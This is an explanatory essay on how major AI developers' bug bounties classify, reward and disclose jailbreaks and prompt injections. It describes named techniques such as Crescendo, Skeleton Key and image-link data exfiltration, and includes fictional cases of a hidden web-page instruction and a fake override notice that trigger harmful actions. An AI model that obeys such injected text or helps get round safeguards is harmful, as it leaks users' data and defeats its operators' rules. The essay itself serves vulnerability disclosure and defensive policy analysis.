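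These reasons justify a narrow scope and careful rules better than they justify excluding every jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for selected jailbreaks instead of excluding them all.

### Repairs that take long-term work on the model

Google also argues that jailbreaks need a different kind of repair. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), by two Google vice presidents, says that the company's AI safety teams must diagnose the model's behaviour and then do "long-term, model-wide safety training". A security team can't simply send a report to the programmer responsible for a faulty line of code.

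But Google's other programmes don't require a quick or complete fix. Google says in its abuse rules that abuse risks, unlike security vulnerabilities, are often inherent in a product's features, so it may have to limit the harm while leaving the feature in place. It still paid between $100 and $13,337 for such reports. Prompt injection also has no complete fix, which is one reason OWASP groups it with jailbreaking. Yet Google offers its highest AI reward for injections that take over a victim's account.

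Google could reply that it can contain an injection by changing the product around the model. Kotsovinos and Flynn say agents should have clearly defined human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. If a calendar event can make Google Home unlock a door, engineers could require the owner to confirm every unlocking. The injection could still fool the model, but it would no longer open the door. No similar change helps when the answer itself is harmful, because the person asking for it would confirm the request.

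This is the best argument for treating the two differently, and it is consistent with product teams acting on bounty reports. However, developers can also put filters around a model to stop jailbreaks, which weakens the argument. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested a way to update such filters quickly. The researchers took one example of each type of jailbreak, generated many similar ones from it, and trained an input-screening model to recognise them. This reduced the success rate of attacks like those in the training data by an average of 99.6%, and of attacks that differed from them by 93.6%.

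Those results date from 2024, and attackers have had two years to develop new methods. Still, the defence depends on someone supplying the first example of each new type of jailbreak, which is a good reason to encourage people to report them.

Harm to someone's account or data therefore explains Google's rules better than the difficulty of repair, which can't fully account for them. Google's main bounty uses the same test, since it looks for effects on the confidentiality or integrity of user data. The categories for model theft and unauthorised use of features extend this protection to Google's own property. The scheme doesn't cover harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a weapon built with a jailbroken model's help.

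### An unlimited supply of jailbreaks

The best-known reason for the exclusion comes from Brown and Jaycox, who wrote in December 2024 that there may be "an infinite number of possible jailbreaks for any particular model" and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible. They presented this as one of the reasons behind the 2023 decision, although Google had not included it in the criteria. They also said that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects".

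Vassilev's later proof that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt supports the claim about mitigation. Adding a guardrail only produces another finite set, which some other prompt can defeat. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) explains that the proof builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 finding that a system with a finite number of rules has limits on what it can prove.

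The proof doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find that prompt. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, is quoted on the company's classifiers in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*. He said that no security system is perfect and that requiring enough effort "deters a lot of people". By that reasoning, a bounty could be worthwhile even if it never came close to finding every jailbreak, because each repair could make the next attack take more effort.

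Cost is a better reason for Google to exclude jailbreaks. With an unlimited supply of jailbreaks, people could keep submitting small variations and asking to be paid for each, and they could use AI to automate the search. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty in October 2026, after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. An open offer to pay for any jailbreak of Gemini would probably attract even more. Google could limit submissions by paying only for methods that work across a fixed set of dangerous questions.

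### Reporting a jailbreak through the product

Google still asks people to report jailbreaks, but through the feedback function inside each AI product rather than through the VRP. Kotsovinos and Flynn say that this function automatically records details such as the model version and the user's context. This should help the safety team reproduce the jailbreak, since a written report may leave out details the team needs.

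Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*, but a jailbreak confined to the user's own session was not eligible for any of that money. The finder of such a jailbreak also loses public credit. The VRP has a leaderboard, and under the old abuse rules even a report with low impact and low probability could earn a mention in Google's hall of fame.

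The disclosure process is also less clear for jailbreaks reported through the product. Under the VRP, finders give Google reasonable notice before they publish, and Google often comments on shared drafts. "We buy bugs, not silence", Brown and Jaycox write. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain what the safety teams learn from in-product feedback, but they don't promise the sender a reply or say when Google will act. A finder who wants to publish responsibly may not know whether the jailbreak still works on other people's accounts, or whether anyone at Google has read the report.

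Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, which gives some reassurance to people who have to request forbidden content to test its safeguards. Brown and Jaycox say these exceptions allow journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons, but they don't describe the exceptions as a promise not to take legal action.

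The feedback function is better suited to reporting a single bad answer than a jailbreak method that works on many questions or on several companies' models. Someone who finds such a method could also report it to CERT/CC.

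## Microsoft rates security flaws and content issues separately

Microsoft, like Google, pays for prompt injections that harm other users but not for jailbreaks that only produce text in the user's own session. Unlike Google, it takes both kinds of report through its security team's portal and publishes criteria for both. It rates the severity of security flaws but classifies content issues only as in or out of scope for investigation, so a jailbreak that produces forbidden text gets no severity rating, however dangerous the text is.

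### From a severity table to two classifications

A bug bar is a table that a software company uses to decide how serious a reported flaw is. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports from outside researchers, has separate bug bars for Windows, online services and AI. Each rates flaws as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, based on their type and effects. The rating helps determine how soon engineers repair the flaw. For online services, Microsoft says it always prioritizes fixing Critical and Important issues.

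The AI version dates from August 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced three categories of flaw:

- **Inference manipulation:** changing a model's response to a request without changing the model itself.
- **Model manipulation:** tampering with a model during training, for example by poisoning its data.
- **Inferential information disclosure:** using a model's answers to work out something secret, such as its training data or another user's input.

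Microsoft's closest category to jailbreaks is inference manipulation. In 2023, it included "command injection", a term Microsoft preferred to "prompt injection" because getting text into a prompt is not a vulnerability on its own. Inserted text may expose a flaw if it makes the model do a completely different task, but not if it only adds irrelevant information. Command injection also covered instructions hidden in images.

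Microsoft treated a manipulated response as out of scope if only the attacker saw it, which excluded the swearing chatbot. It asked researchers to report such cases through the product's feedback channel, as they would other non-security bugs.

Microsoft's first AI bounty, launched that October, was less clear about this. According to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*, the examples of eligible flaws included bypassing Bing chat's restrictions on behaviour or session length, which many jailbreaks do. But a report also needed a rating of Important or Critical, and the bug bar did not rate attacks that affected only the attacker. In November 2024, Microsoft replaced the list of in-scope vulnerabilities in the bounty's rules with a reference to the bug bar.

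Microsoft probably added the content classification in late 2025. In July 2024, Microsoft researcher Andrew Paverd said on a company podcast (Microsoft, 2024) that the bug bar was "focused on security issues" for the moment. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025), from February 2025, still used the bug bar's 2023 title. In a version with that title, Microsoft labelled some results "content-related issue", but said only that it assessed these separately under its responsible AI principles.

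By May 2026, the bounty rules referred to the "Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems". Microsoft may have introduced this title on 16 September 2025, the date of the last recorded change to the list of exclusions in the revision history of its *Copilot Bounty Program*. It also dropped model manipulation from the awards that day to match the bug bar. The new title could instead have come with an update to links and wording that December.

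### Rating an injection by its result

The later bug bar uses the ordinary term "prompt injection" and rates it by what the attacker can do to someone else. The Copilot bounty, which covers Microsoft's consumer chatbot, then sets a price for each severity. These are the awards for a complete report of inference manipulation:

| What the injection allows | Classification | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Taking another user's data or using their privileges, with no interaction from them | Critical | $8,000 |
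| The same, but the victim has to do something, such as click | Important | $4,000 |
| Only influencing the model's output | Content-related issue | None |

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) described two attacks that show the difference between its Critical and Important ratings. Both use indirect injection to get the model to find some of the victim's data, encode it, and add it to a web address on the attacker's server.

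If the model outputs that address as the source of an image, the victim's browser automatically sends the data to the attacker when it tries to load the image. This flaw is Critical by the bug bar's criteria. If the model makes the same mistake but outputs the address as a link, the data leaves only when the victim clicks, so the flaw is Important.

Microsoft would probably rate the flaw in the first section's email assistant as Critical. The owner has to ask for a summary of the day's mail, but that is ordinary use, and interaction in the bug bar's examples means clicks. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the table alone doesn't determine every rating.

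Rating by result also affects how Microsoft repairs these flaws. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that used images to leak data, Microsoft blocked that route and similar ones, such as certain untrusted links. Microsoft can therefore close a security report without making the model better at recognising an injection.

The focus on data and privileges may leave out some harm to other people. In 2023, Microsoft gave higher severity to manipulated responses used in decisions that affect other users. Its later criteria for prompt injection cover only taking another user's data and performing privileged actions on their behalf. Under a literal reading, the NCSC's example of a CV with hidden instructions might count as only a content-related issue, although other applicants could lose a job because of the rigged hiring decision.

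Microsoft also puts extracting a system prompt out of scope, whatever the prompt contains. In 2023, the severity depended on how confidential the prompt was. OWASP, by contrast, lists leaked system prompts as a separate risk. Microsoft still treats extracting another user's input as a vulnerability and rates it Important if the input is confidential.

### How Microsoft assesses content

For content issues, Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, and this half of the bug bar has no equivalent of Critical or Important. The categories closest to jailbreaks are malicious uses and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Both describe what the model produced, so a report can fit either category whether or not the finder needed a jailbreak to get the answer.

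Microsoft considers the depth of the response, whether the information is publicly available, and the nature of the interaction. Depth could distinguish a general account of how nerve agents affect the body from usable instructions for making them. Public availability matters because a model adds little danger by repeating what anyone can find in a library. Google's 2023 criteria contained a similar rule.

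The nature of the interaction is harder to apply to jailbreaks. A model that gives dangerous advice in response to an innocent question could harm people who never wanted it. When someone gets the same advice after an hour of persuasion, safeguards meant to stop determined users have failed, and those users are more likely to act on what they learn. If Microsoft gave less weight to answers that took effort to obtain, it could underrate the most skilful jailbreaks.

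These factors suit a content report better than the security criteria would. A finder doesn't have to argue that a weapon recipe violates anyone's confidentiality, and Microsoft doesn't have to treat a rude joke as a security flaw. The drawback is that "in scope" covers very different reports, so an outsider can't tell from the label whether Microsoft considers a particular jailbreak an emergency or something to address in the next round of training.

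According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), expert teams assess concerns submitted through the researcher portal and decide whether they need an incident response. If they do, specialists coordinate the search for the cause, the mitigation and communication, and usually review the case afterwards. Staff could therefore treat a dangerous jailbreak as urgent even though the bug bar gives it no severity, but they would be using their own judgment, and the finder would have no published rule to cite.

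### A jailbreak as a technique

Microsoft has chosen not to rate jailbreaks themselves since at least June 2024. In its guide that month, it defined a jailbreak as a technique that can make a safeguard fail. It wrote that jailbreaks "should not have an incident severity of their own" and that severity should come from the consequence of the whole event. A diagram in the guide separates the technique from the system it affects, the harm it causes and the mitigation.

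In one of the guide's examples, a user gets instructions for a firebomb through Crescendo, a technique that steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns. The same technique might get another system to insult someone or run a malicious command. A single severity rating for Crescendo would be too high for the insult or too low for the command.

The guide also listed the harms a jailbreak could cause under two headings, but the division doesn't match the later bug bar well. "AI safety and security risks" included generating ransomware and stealing sensitive data. "Responsible AI risks" included instructions for other dangerous or criminal activity and rigged decisions about loans and hiring. But a jailbreak that produces ransomware for the user who asked for it doesn't yet give access to anyone else's data or account, so it seems closer to a malicious use in the content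 classification.

### A universal jailbreak that has not yet caused harm

Suppose a researcher finds one method that gets a Microsoft chatbot to answer every kind of forbidden question, tests it privately, and reports it before anyone else learns of it. Nobody has lost data or built a weapon, and only the researcher has seen any offensive answers.

Under the security half of the bug bar, this report would have no severity, because the method gives no access to another user's data or privileges. It could be in scope under the content half, but that would depend heavily on which answer the researcher submitted. Detailed instructions for a nerve agent would have a good chance of qualifying, and a string of swear words a much smaller one, even though the method could have produced either. Researchers would then have a reason to extract the most dangerous answer they could, which careful researchers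 might prefer not to do.

Microsoft's 2024 principle doesn't have to work this way. Ordinary vulnerability ratings also depend on consequences, but these only have to be possible. Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical because it "allows an attacker" to take data, and a researcher can report the flaw before any attacker has used it. Microsoft could likewise rate a universal jailbreak by the worst answers it makes available, and it would still be rating the consequence rather than the technique.

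The difficulty may come partly from the phrase "incident severity". After an incident, investigators can find out what a jailbreak produced and who saw it, and rate that. When someone reports an unused method, there is no incident to rate, so it is more useful to assess how much harm the method would allow, which depends partly on its reach. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* warns that a successful jailbreak could defeat all or most of the safeguards a vendor has trained into a model.

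An assessment of possible harm would still need limits, because few testers can check every forbidden topic, and a method that works on a chatbot's milder rules may fail on its strictest ones. Microsoft could test the reported method on a fixed set of dangerous questions, so that the result would not depend on the example the finder chose. But the bug bar offers only "in scope" and "out of scope", so Microsoft could not use it to record how widely the method worked, and a universal jailbreak would get the same classification as a single detailed answer about nerve agents.

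### Payment, credit and later changes

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, as revised in October 2026, lists content-related issues among the submissions that typically don't qualify for a bounty, along with prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Finders can still report content issues through the MSRC portal by choosing "AI derived harm" in the form's security impact section.

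Using one portal helps when a finder doesn't know which half of the bug bar applies. The bounty rules also call for the conversation's identifier, which should help staff find the exchange. A user can get the identifier by typing a short command in Copilot.

Microsoft's bounty pays between $100 and $30,000 for security flaws. Flaws rated Moderate became eligible in February 2025. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the listed award, so one on Critical inference manipulation earns $800 instead of $8,000. If a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest. An injection that leaks data might therefore earn up to $12,000 if Microsoft accepts it as information disclosure.

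In December 2025, Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) extended awards beyond the individual bounty programmes. Under the Copilot rules, an out-of-scope submission, which could include a content report, may now qualify under a Standard Award Policy. A jailbreak that only produces text still seems unlikely to qualify, because Microsoft says its bounties are for technical vulnerabilities with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on customers' security.

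Public credit is easier to get than payment, but it is not guaranteed. Microsoft says that a submission without an award may earn an acknowledgement if it leads to a vulnerability fix. The MSRC keeps a separate list for AI safety, but in November 2025 that list in Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* had only one entry, dated 31 January 2025, for David Noever of PeopleTec. In the list's introduction, Microsoft thanks people for reporting "security vulnerabilities", so it is unclear how readily it would credit someone for a content report.

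The list's length is a poor guide to how many content reports Microsoft receives or acts on. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 11,000 submissions to the MSRC in 2025, but that figure includes reports of every kind. Microsoft also wrote incident response playbooks on 13 topics that year.

The process after submission is clearer for security flaws than for jailbreaks, which rarely have a clear endpoint. According to Microsoft's *Report an issue and submission guidelines*, the MSRC generally replies within one business day. A confirmed vulnerability gets a case number and a case manager, and the finder may discuss it publicly once Microsoft has fixed it.

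Some jailbreaks may also have to be reported to another company, because Microsoft's bounty rules direct reports of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models straight to OpenAI. A finder who gets past Copilot's safeguards often can't tell whether the flaw is in an underlying model or in the filters and instructions Microsoft has added, and so may have to guess where to report it.

Microsoft says it may modify the bug bar's classifications at any time. It also acknowledges that the bug bar may not include every type of vulnerability, and reserves the right to classify anything missing at its own discretion. It could therefore add a severity scale for content, or start rating universal jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, without a standards body's agreement.

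## OpenAI and Anthropic pay for selected jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public security bounties, as Google and Microsoft do, but both run separate programmes that pay for some. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 and Anthropic up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here means one method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions about biological threats. Participants have to apply in advance and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also takes reports of jailbreaks that defeat the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

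### OpenAI's 2023 reason for excluding jailbreaks

OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April 2023 through Bugcrowd, which runs such programmes for clients. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported that rewards ran from $200 to $20,000 and that the programme excluded problems with the models themselves. TechTarget quoted OpenAI as explaining that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that they often needed substantial research. Google gave a similar reason for its own exclusion two and a half years later.

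By July 2024, the bounty's rules excluded jailbreaks, getting the model to explain "how to do bad things" or write malicious code, and several kinds of hallucination, such as a model pretending to reveal secrets. The content of a prompt or response could earn a reward only if it also had a verifiable effect on the security of one of OpenAI's services. A user who got ChatGPT to explain how to make a nerve agent would earn nothing, but a user whose prompt also exposed another customer's files might be paid.

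OpenAI directed these reports to a feedback form so its researchers could use them to improve the model. It also extended its safe harbour to research on model issues, provided the research followed the bounty's rules. A company can therefore refuse to pay for jailbreaks and still give legal protection to the people who look for them.

### A safety bounty that also excludes jailbreaks

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for issues that pose meaningful risks even if they "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this program too, although they seem to fit that description well.

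Much of what the programme accepts involves agents. It covers cases where a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's private information. It also covers agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale or cause some other plausible and material harm. Apart from agent problems, OpenAI accepts reports of leaks of its proprietary information, including details of its models' reasoning, and of ways to evade account bans or controls on automation.

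The attack on the email assistant from the first section would fall under OpenAI's safety programme, but Microsoft would rate it as a security flaw. The two companies separate safety from security differently, though both would pay for the report. The label matters less to the finder than it might, because OpenAI's safety and security teams both sort the reports and can move them between programmes.

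A third-party injection has to work at least 50% of the time. Staff can check this threshold by running the attack repeatedly, but it is a poor measure of danger. A hidden instruction that worked on 10% of assistants would fall far below the threshold, but if a stranger emailed it to 1,000 people, about 100 of them would lose data.

OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws outside its list if they offer "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Similarly, ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that every submission to the programme must concern a design or implementation flaw in a current product, and that OpenAI must be able to address the flaw through clear steps. OpenAI says it pays for bug fixes, not for general improvements.

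OpenAI now in effect uses its 2023 reason for excluding jailbreaks as a test that some of them might pass. Time Bandit, the jailbreak in CERT/CC's first note, might pass because engineers could presumably make ChatGPT's warning block the answer without retraining the model.

The condition about harm may be harder to meet. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon, the people in danger are probably not its users, so a literal reading of "user harm" would exclude the most dangerous jailbreaks. OpenAI also rules out jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, but it doesn't say how it would treat dangerous information that is hard to find. It says it periodically runs private bounties on particular kinds of harm, including biological risks.

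### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began these private bounties with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get the agent to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat, with no earlier messages to prepare the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the challenge and added that the prompt must not trigger moderation, so entrants had to get past the checks around the model as well as its training to refuse.

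| Round | Product | Number of questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five | $25,000 |
| From July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 |

In both 2025 rounds, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) no longer included that prize, and its questions covered only biology. In every round, OpenAI has had discretion to give smaller awards for partial success.

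In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 round into a continuing programme with rolling applications, and it still listed the same terms at the end of October. OpenAI tells participants when the scope changes, so outsiders may not know which model the programme currently covers. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's bug bounty could now earn up to $172,000, more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

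In these bounties, a "universal" jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer all of the biology questions. Such a prompt could win the full reward even if it worked on no other subject. Getting the model to swear, write malware or produce hate speech would win nothing on its own.

Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI also invites people from a list of biology testers it has vetted. All participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the rounds up to April 2026, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

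### Where Anthropic sends reports of jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in the company's websites and applications, such as SQL injection. It excludes adversarial testing of models and issues with the content of prompts and responses. Anthropic says it welcomes reports of jailbreaks but asks people to send them to a separate user-safety email address, with enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem.

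In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed an older disclosure programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and moved its security reports to a public bounty there. Anthropic says the bounty is for flaws in its infrastructure and code. A way to make Claude Code, its programming tool, run commands without the user's permission counts as a vulnerability, but a jailbreak that makes Claude explain how to build a weapon does not.

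Anthropic's bounty rules list a model bug bounty address for jailbreak reports, but a summary of its voluntary commitments lists the user-safety address, so someone who finds a jailbreak may not know which to use.

Whether a jailbreak is classified as a security or a safety issue also affects what the finder can expect. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, do its best to keep the finder informed, and not take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. That policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so it is unclear whether these promises cover someone who emails a jailbreak. OpenAI's 2024 rules, by contrast, explicitly extended safe harbour to research on model issues.

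### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic announced a new bounty in August 2024, when it already had an invitation-only one for safety problems in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) put the top reward at $15,000. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, participants tested an unreleased safeguard system for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

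The next round, in May 2025, paid up to $25,000 and no longer covered cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes the round's target as an updated version of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that follow a written list of principles about what content to allow. Participants tested the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme focused on Claude Opus 4.

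By May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that got past its classifiers. Participants receive free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers, along with a set of questions about biological threats. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It also uses the attempts to check whether its monitoring systems detect them.

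Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, the other participants, or details of the models and safeguards. They also may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has resolved. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish the data participants submit.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* invites anyone, including people outside the programme, to use an open form to submit universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, but it doesn't mention payment. Anthropic introduced this route in May 2025 for jailbreaks circulating on public platforms such as social media.

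### Jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic returned to cybersecurity with a HackerOne programme for potential cyber jailbreaks of the model. It announced the programme in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the US government lifted export controls on the model. Unlike the biology bounty, the programme was not limited to universal jailbreaks. Anthropic mentioned no reward or confidentiality terms in the announcement or in its more detailed post a few days later.

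In that later post, Anthropic said the safeguards should block ransomware, other malware and attacks on physical systems such as power and water. They should also block some legitimate security work, such as writing exploits, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts. The classifiers should allow ordinary debugging and the repair of known flaws. Cheating at games and fraud without malware fall outside their scope, so getting Fable 5 to write a scam letter would not defeat them.

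Anthropic also drafted a scale for rating these jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
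- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Anthropic assesses capability gain first. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, Anthropic adds up the scores to set a provisional level, which it may raise but not lower. It might raise the level if the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if there was no quick way to stop the jailbreak.

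Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's rating depends on timing. Assuming no other tool could detect the flaw at that time, a jailbreak that made a model find it would have given attackers a capability they couldn't get elsewhere. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can find Log4Shell.

By this measure, the Amazon finding that led to the export controls would probably have scored very low. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. However, Anthropic wrote the scale after that dispute and has an interest in a measure that supports its account. It developed the draft with partners including Amazon and has invited outside criticism.

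The scale also affects how quickly Anthropic acts. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, the company says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic has not published a deadline for less severe jailbreaks.

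### How a fixed test makes a jailbreak easier to handle

OpenAI argued in 2023 that model safety issues were not discrete bugs. Its biology bounties partly avoid this problem by defining a discrete failure, in which a prompt gets all five answers from a clean chat. The weakness behind a jailbreak may still be spread throughout the model's training.

Without such a test, people can disagree about whether a safeguard has failed. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release. At the end of June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. An outsider can't easily settle this disagreement, because a "liberated" model could answer a single borderline request or answer everything. If both sides had agreed on a set of questions beforehand, they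 could have compared results. The British agencies advise developers to define success before they invite reports.

In the biology bounties, the company chooses a fixed set of questions, which also limits arguments about severity. A finder doesn't have to look for the most dangerous answer possible, as Microsoft's rules might encourage. The result partly reflects how broadly the method works.

Staff can also use the test to check a report by running the prompt on the same questions. If they confirm the failure, they can pass it to the people responsible for the safeguard and run the prompt again after a repair. A successful retest shows only that the reported prompt no longer works, since an attacker may be able to get the method working again with small changes.

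Duplicates also become easier to handle when the company pays only the first winner. OpenAI did this in the rounds up to April 2026, so it didn't have to decide whether a second successful prompt was a new jailbreak. Anthropic pays for each "novel" jailbreak, so it still has to decide this.

Restricting rewards to universal jailbreaks reduces the number of eligible reports and also has a safety rationale. Anthropic notes in its severity scale that causing harm can require several steps, and that a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them. For example, someone trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to many questions, so a prompt that works on only one may be of limited use.

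A single answer can sometimes cause serious harm. In cybersecurity, Anthropic can therefore raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak because of what the model produced. The published rules of the biology bounties include no similar exception, though OpenAI might make a smaller award for a partial success. A finder whose evidence concerned a chemical weapon, as in the report to SpaceXAI, would have to repeat the attack on biological questions to qualify for either company's current top reward.

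Grading the tests also requires someone to judge whether each answer is accurate and detailed enough, and Anthropic reserves that decision to its "sole criteria and discretion". A participant who disagrees with a grade can't publish the answers for other experts to judge.

### The case for and against private programmes

Anyone can report a jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic, but few people can expect payment. A hobbyist who finds a universal jailbreak could then apply to one of the biology programmes, but might not have the experience the company is looking for. For a method that works only on other subjects, the only options are Anthropic's cyber programme, which has no announced reward, and OpenAI's case-by-case exception. Other finders can use feedback forms and email addresses, but the companies don't promise a decision or a repair.

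In 2024, Anthropic planned to open its bounty more broadly after an initial phase. It now accepts applications all year but still chooses who takes part.

Private programmes can also keep useful information from other developers. Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers in its security bounty from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, but participants in its jailbreak bounty need permission to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme. Jailbreaks are especially likely to affect several companies. CERT/CC found that one method worked on eight services. A participant who discovered a method like that through Anthropic's bounty would need the company's consent to warn OpenAI or ask CERT/CC to coordinate.

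The public also has little way to judge the results, because outsiders can't inspect the questions and participants can't announce that they have beaten the safeguards. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. This allows some outside scrutiny, but not by the public or necessarily by other developers.

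The companies have given mostly practical reasons for restricting access. Anthropic said in 2024 and 2025 that an invitation-only programme would let it refine its processes and give participants timely feedback. In its biology announcements, OpenAI requires non-disclosure agreements but doesn't explain why.

Anthropic gives a clearer reason for secrecy in its cyber severity scale, which rates a jailbreak as more dangerous if it is public. A public jailbreak receives the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. Anthropic also says it wants to find and fix major jailbreaks with its safety partners before malicious actors can use them.

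Both companies have further reasons for caution with biology, though they don't state them. The record of a successful attack includes the dangerous answers as well as the prompt, so publishing it could help someone who never used the model. Publishing the questions could show attackers what the developers consider most dangerous. It could also weaken the test, because a developer might tune its filters to those questions without improving protection on others. Vetting reduces the chance that a participant will misuse what they learn.

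These are good reasons to keep working prompts and hazardous answers private, but weaker reasons for an open-ended ban on discussing jailbreaks that the company has resolved. Under its 2024 security bounty rules, OpenAI aimed to authorise disclosure within 90 days of a report. That may be too soon for a jailbreak, since a method one company has blocked may still work on another's model, but the same risk is a reason to let participants warn other developers privately. OpenAI and Anthropic could also publish how many universal jailbreaks they have confirmed, and how long each took to block, without revealing the methods.

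## Four sample reports sorted under every scheme

Sorting the same reports under each scheme makes the differences easier to see. The four reports below are fictional.

- **Insults:** A user asks a chatbot to play a rude character, and it insults the user, which its developer trained it not to do. Nobody else sees the conversation.
- **Biology:** One reusable prompt gets a chatbot to give detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions about making a biological weapon.
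- **Email:** A web page contains hidden text. When someone asks an AI assistant to summarize the page, the assistant sends that person's recent email to a stranger, without any click.
- **Refund:** An online shop tells its AI support agent, in the system prompt, never to refund orders more than 30 days old. A customer types a fake notice from head office lifting the limit, and the agent refunds a year-old order.

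The insults and biology reports are jailbreaks that defeat the model's training. The email report is an indirect injection. The refund report is a direct injection but not a jailbreak, because the customer overrides the shop's rule and the model's developer doesn't object to refunds.

In the table, "stated" means an organisation has described this kind of case or a category that plainly covers it, and "inferred" means the classification takes some judgment. The entries for developers are for cases where the company receiving the report also runs the product, including the shop.

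| Scheme | Insults | Biology | Email | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Prompt injection, as a jailbreak (stated) | Prompt injection, as a jailbreak (stated) | Indirect prompt injection (stated) | Direct prompt injection or excessive agency (inferred) |
| NIST | Misuse, through a jailbreak (stated) | Misuse, through a jailbreak (stated) | Privacy compromise, through indirect injection (stated) | Integrity violation, perhaps also misuse (inferred) |
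| ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak (stated) | LLM Jailbreak (stated) | LLM Prompt Injection (stated) | Either technique (inferred) |
| Google | Out of scope (stated) | Out of scope (stated) | In scope as a data leak (stated) | Possibly in scope as unauthorised use of a feature (inferred) |
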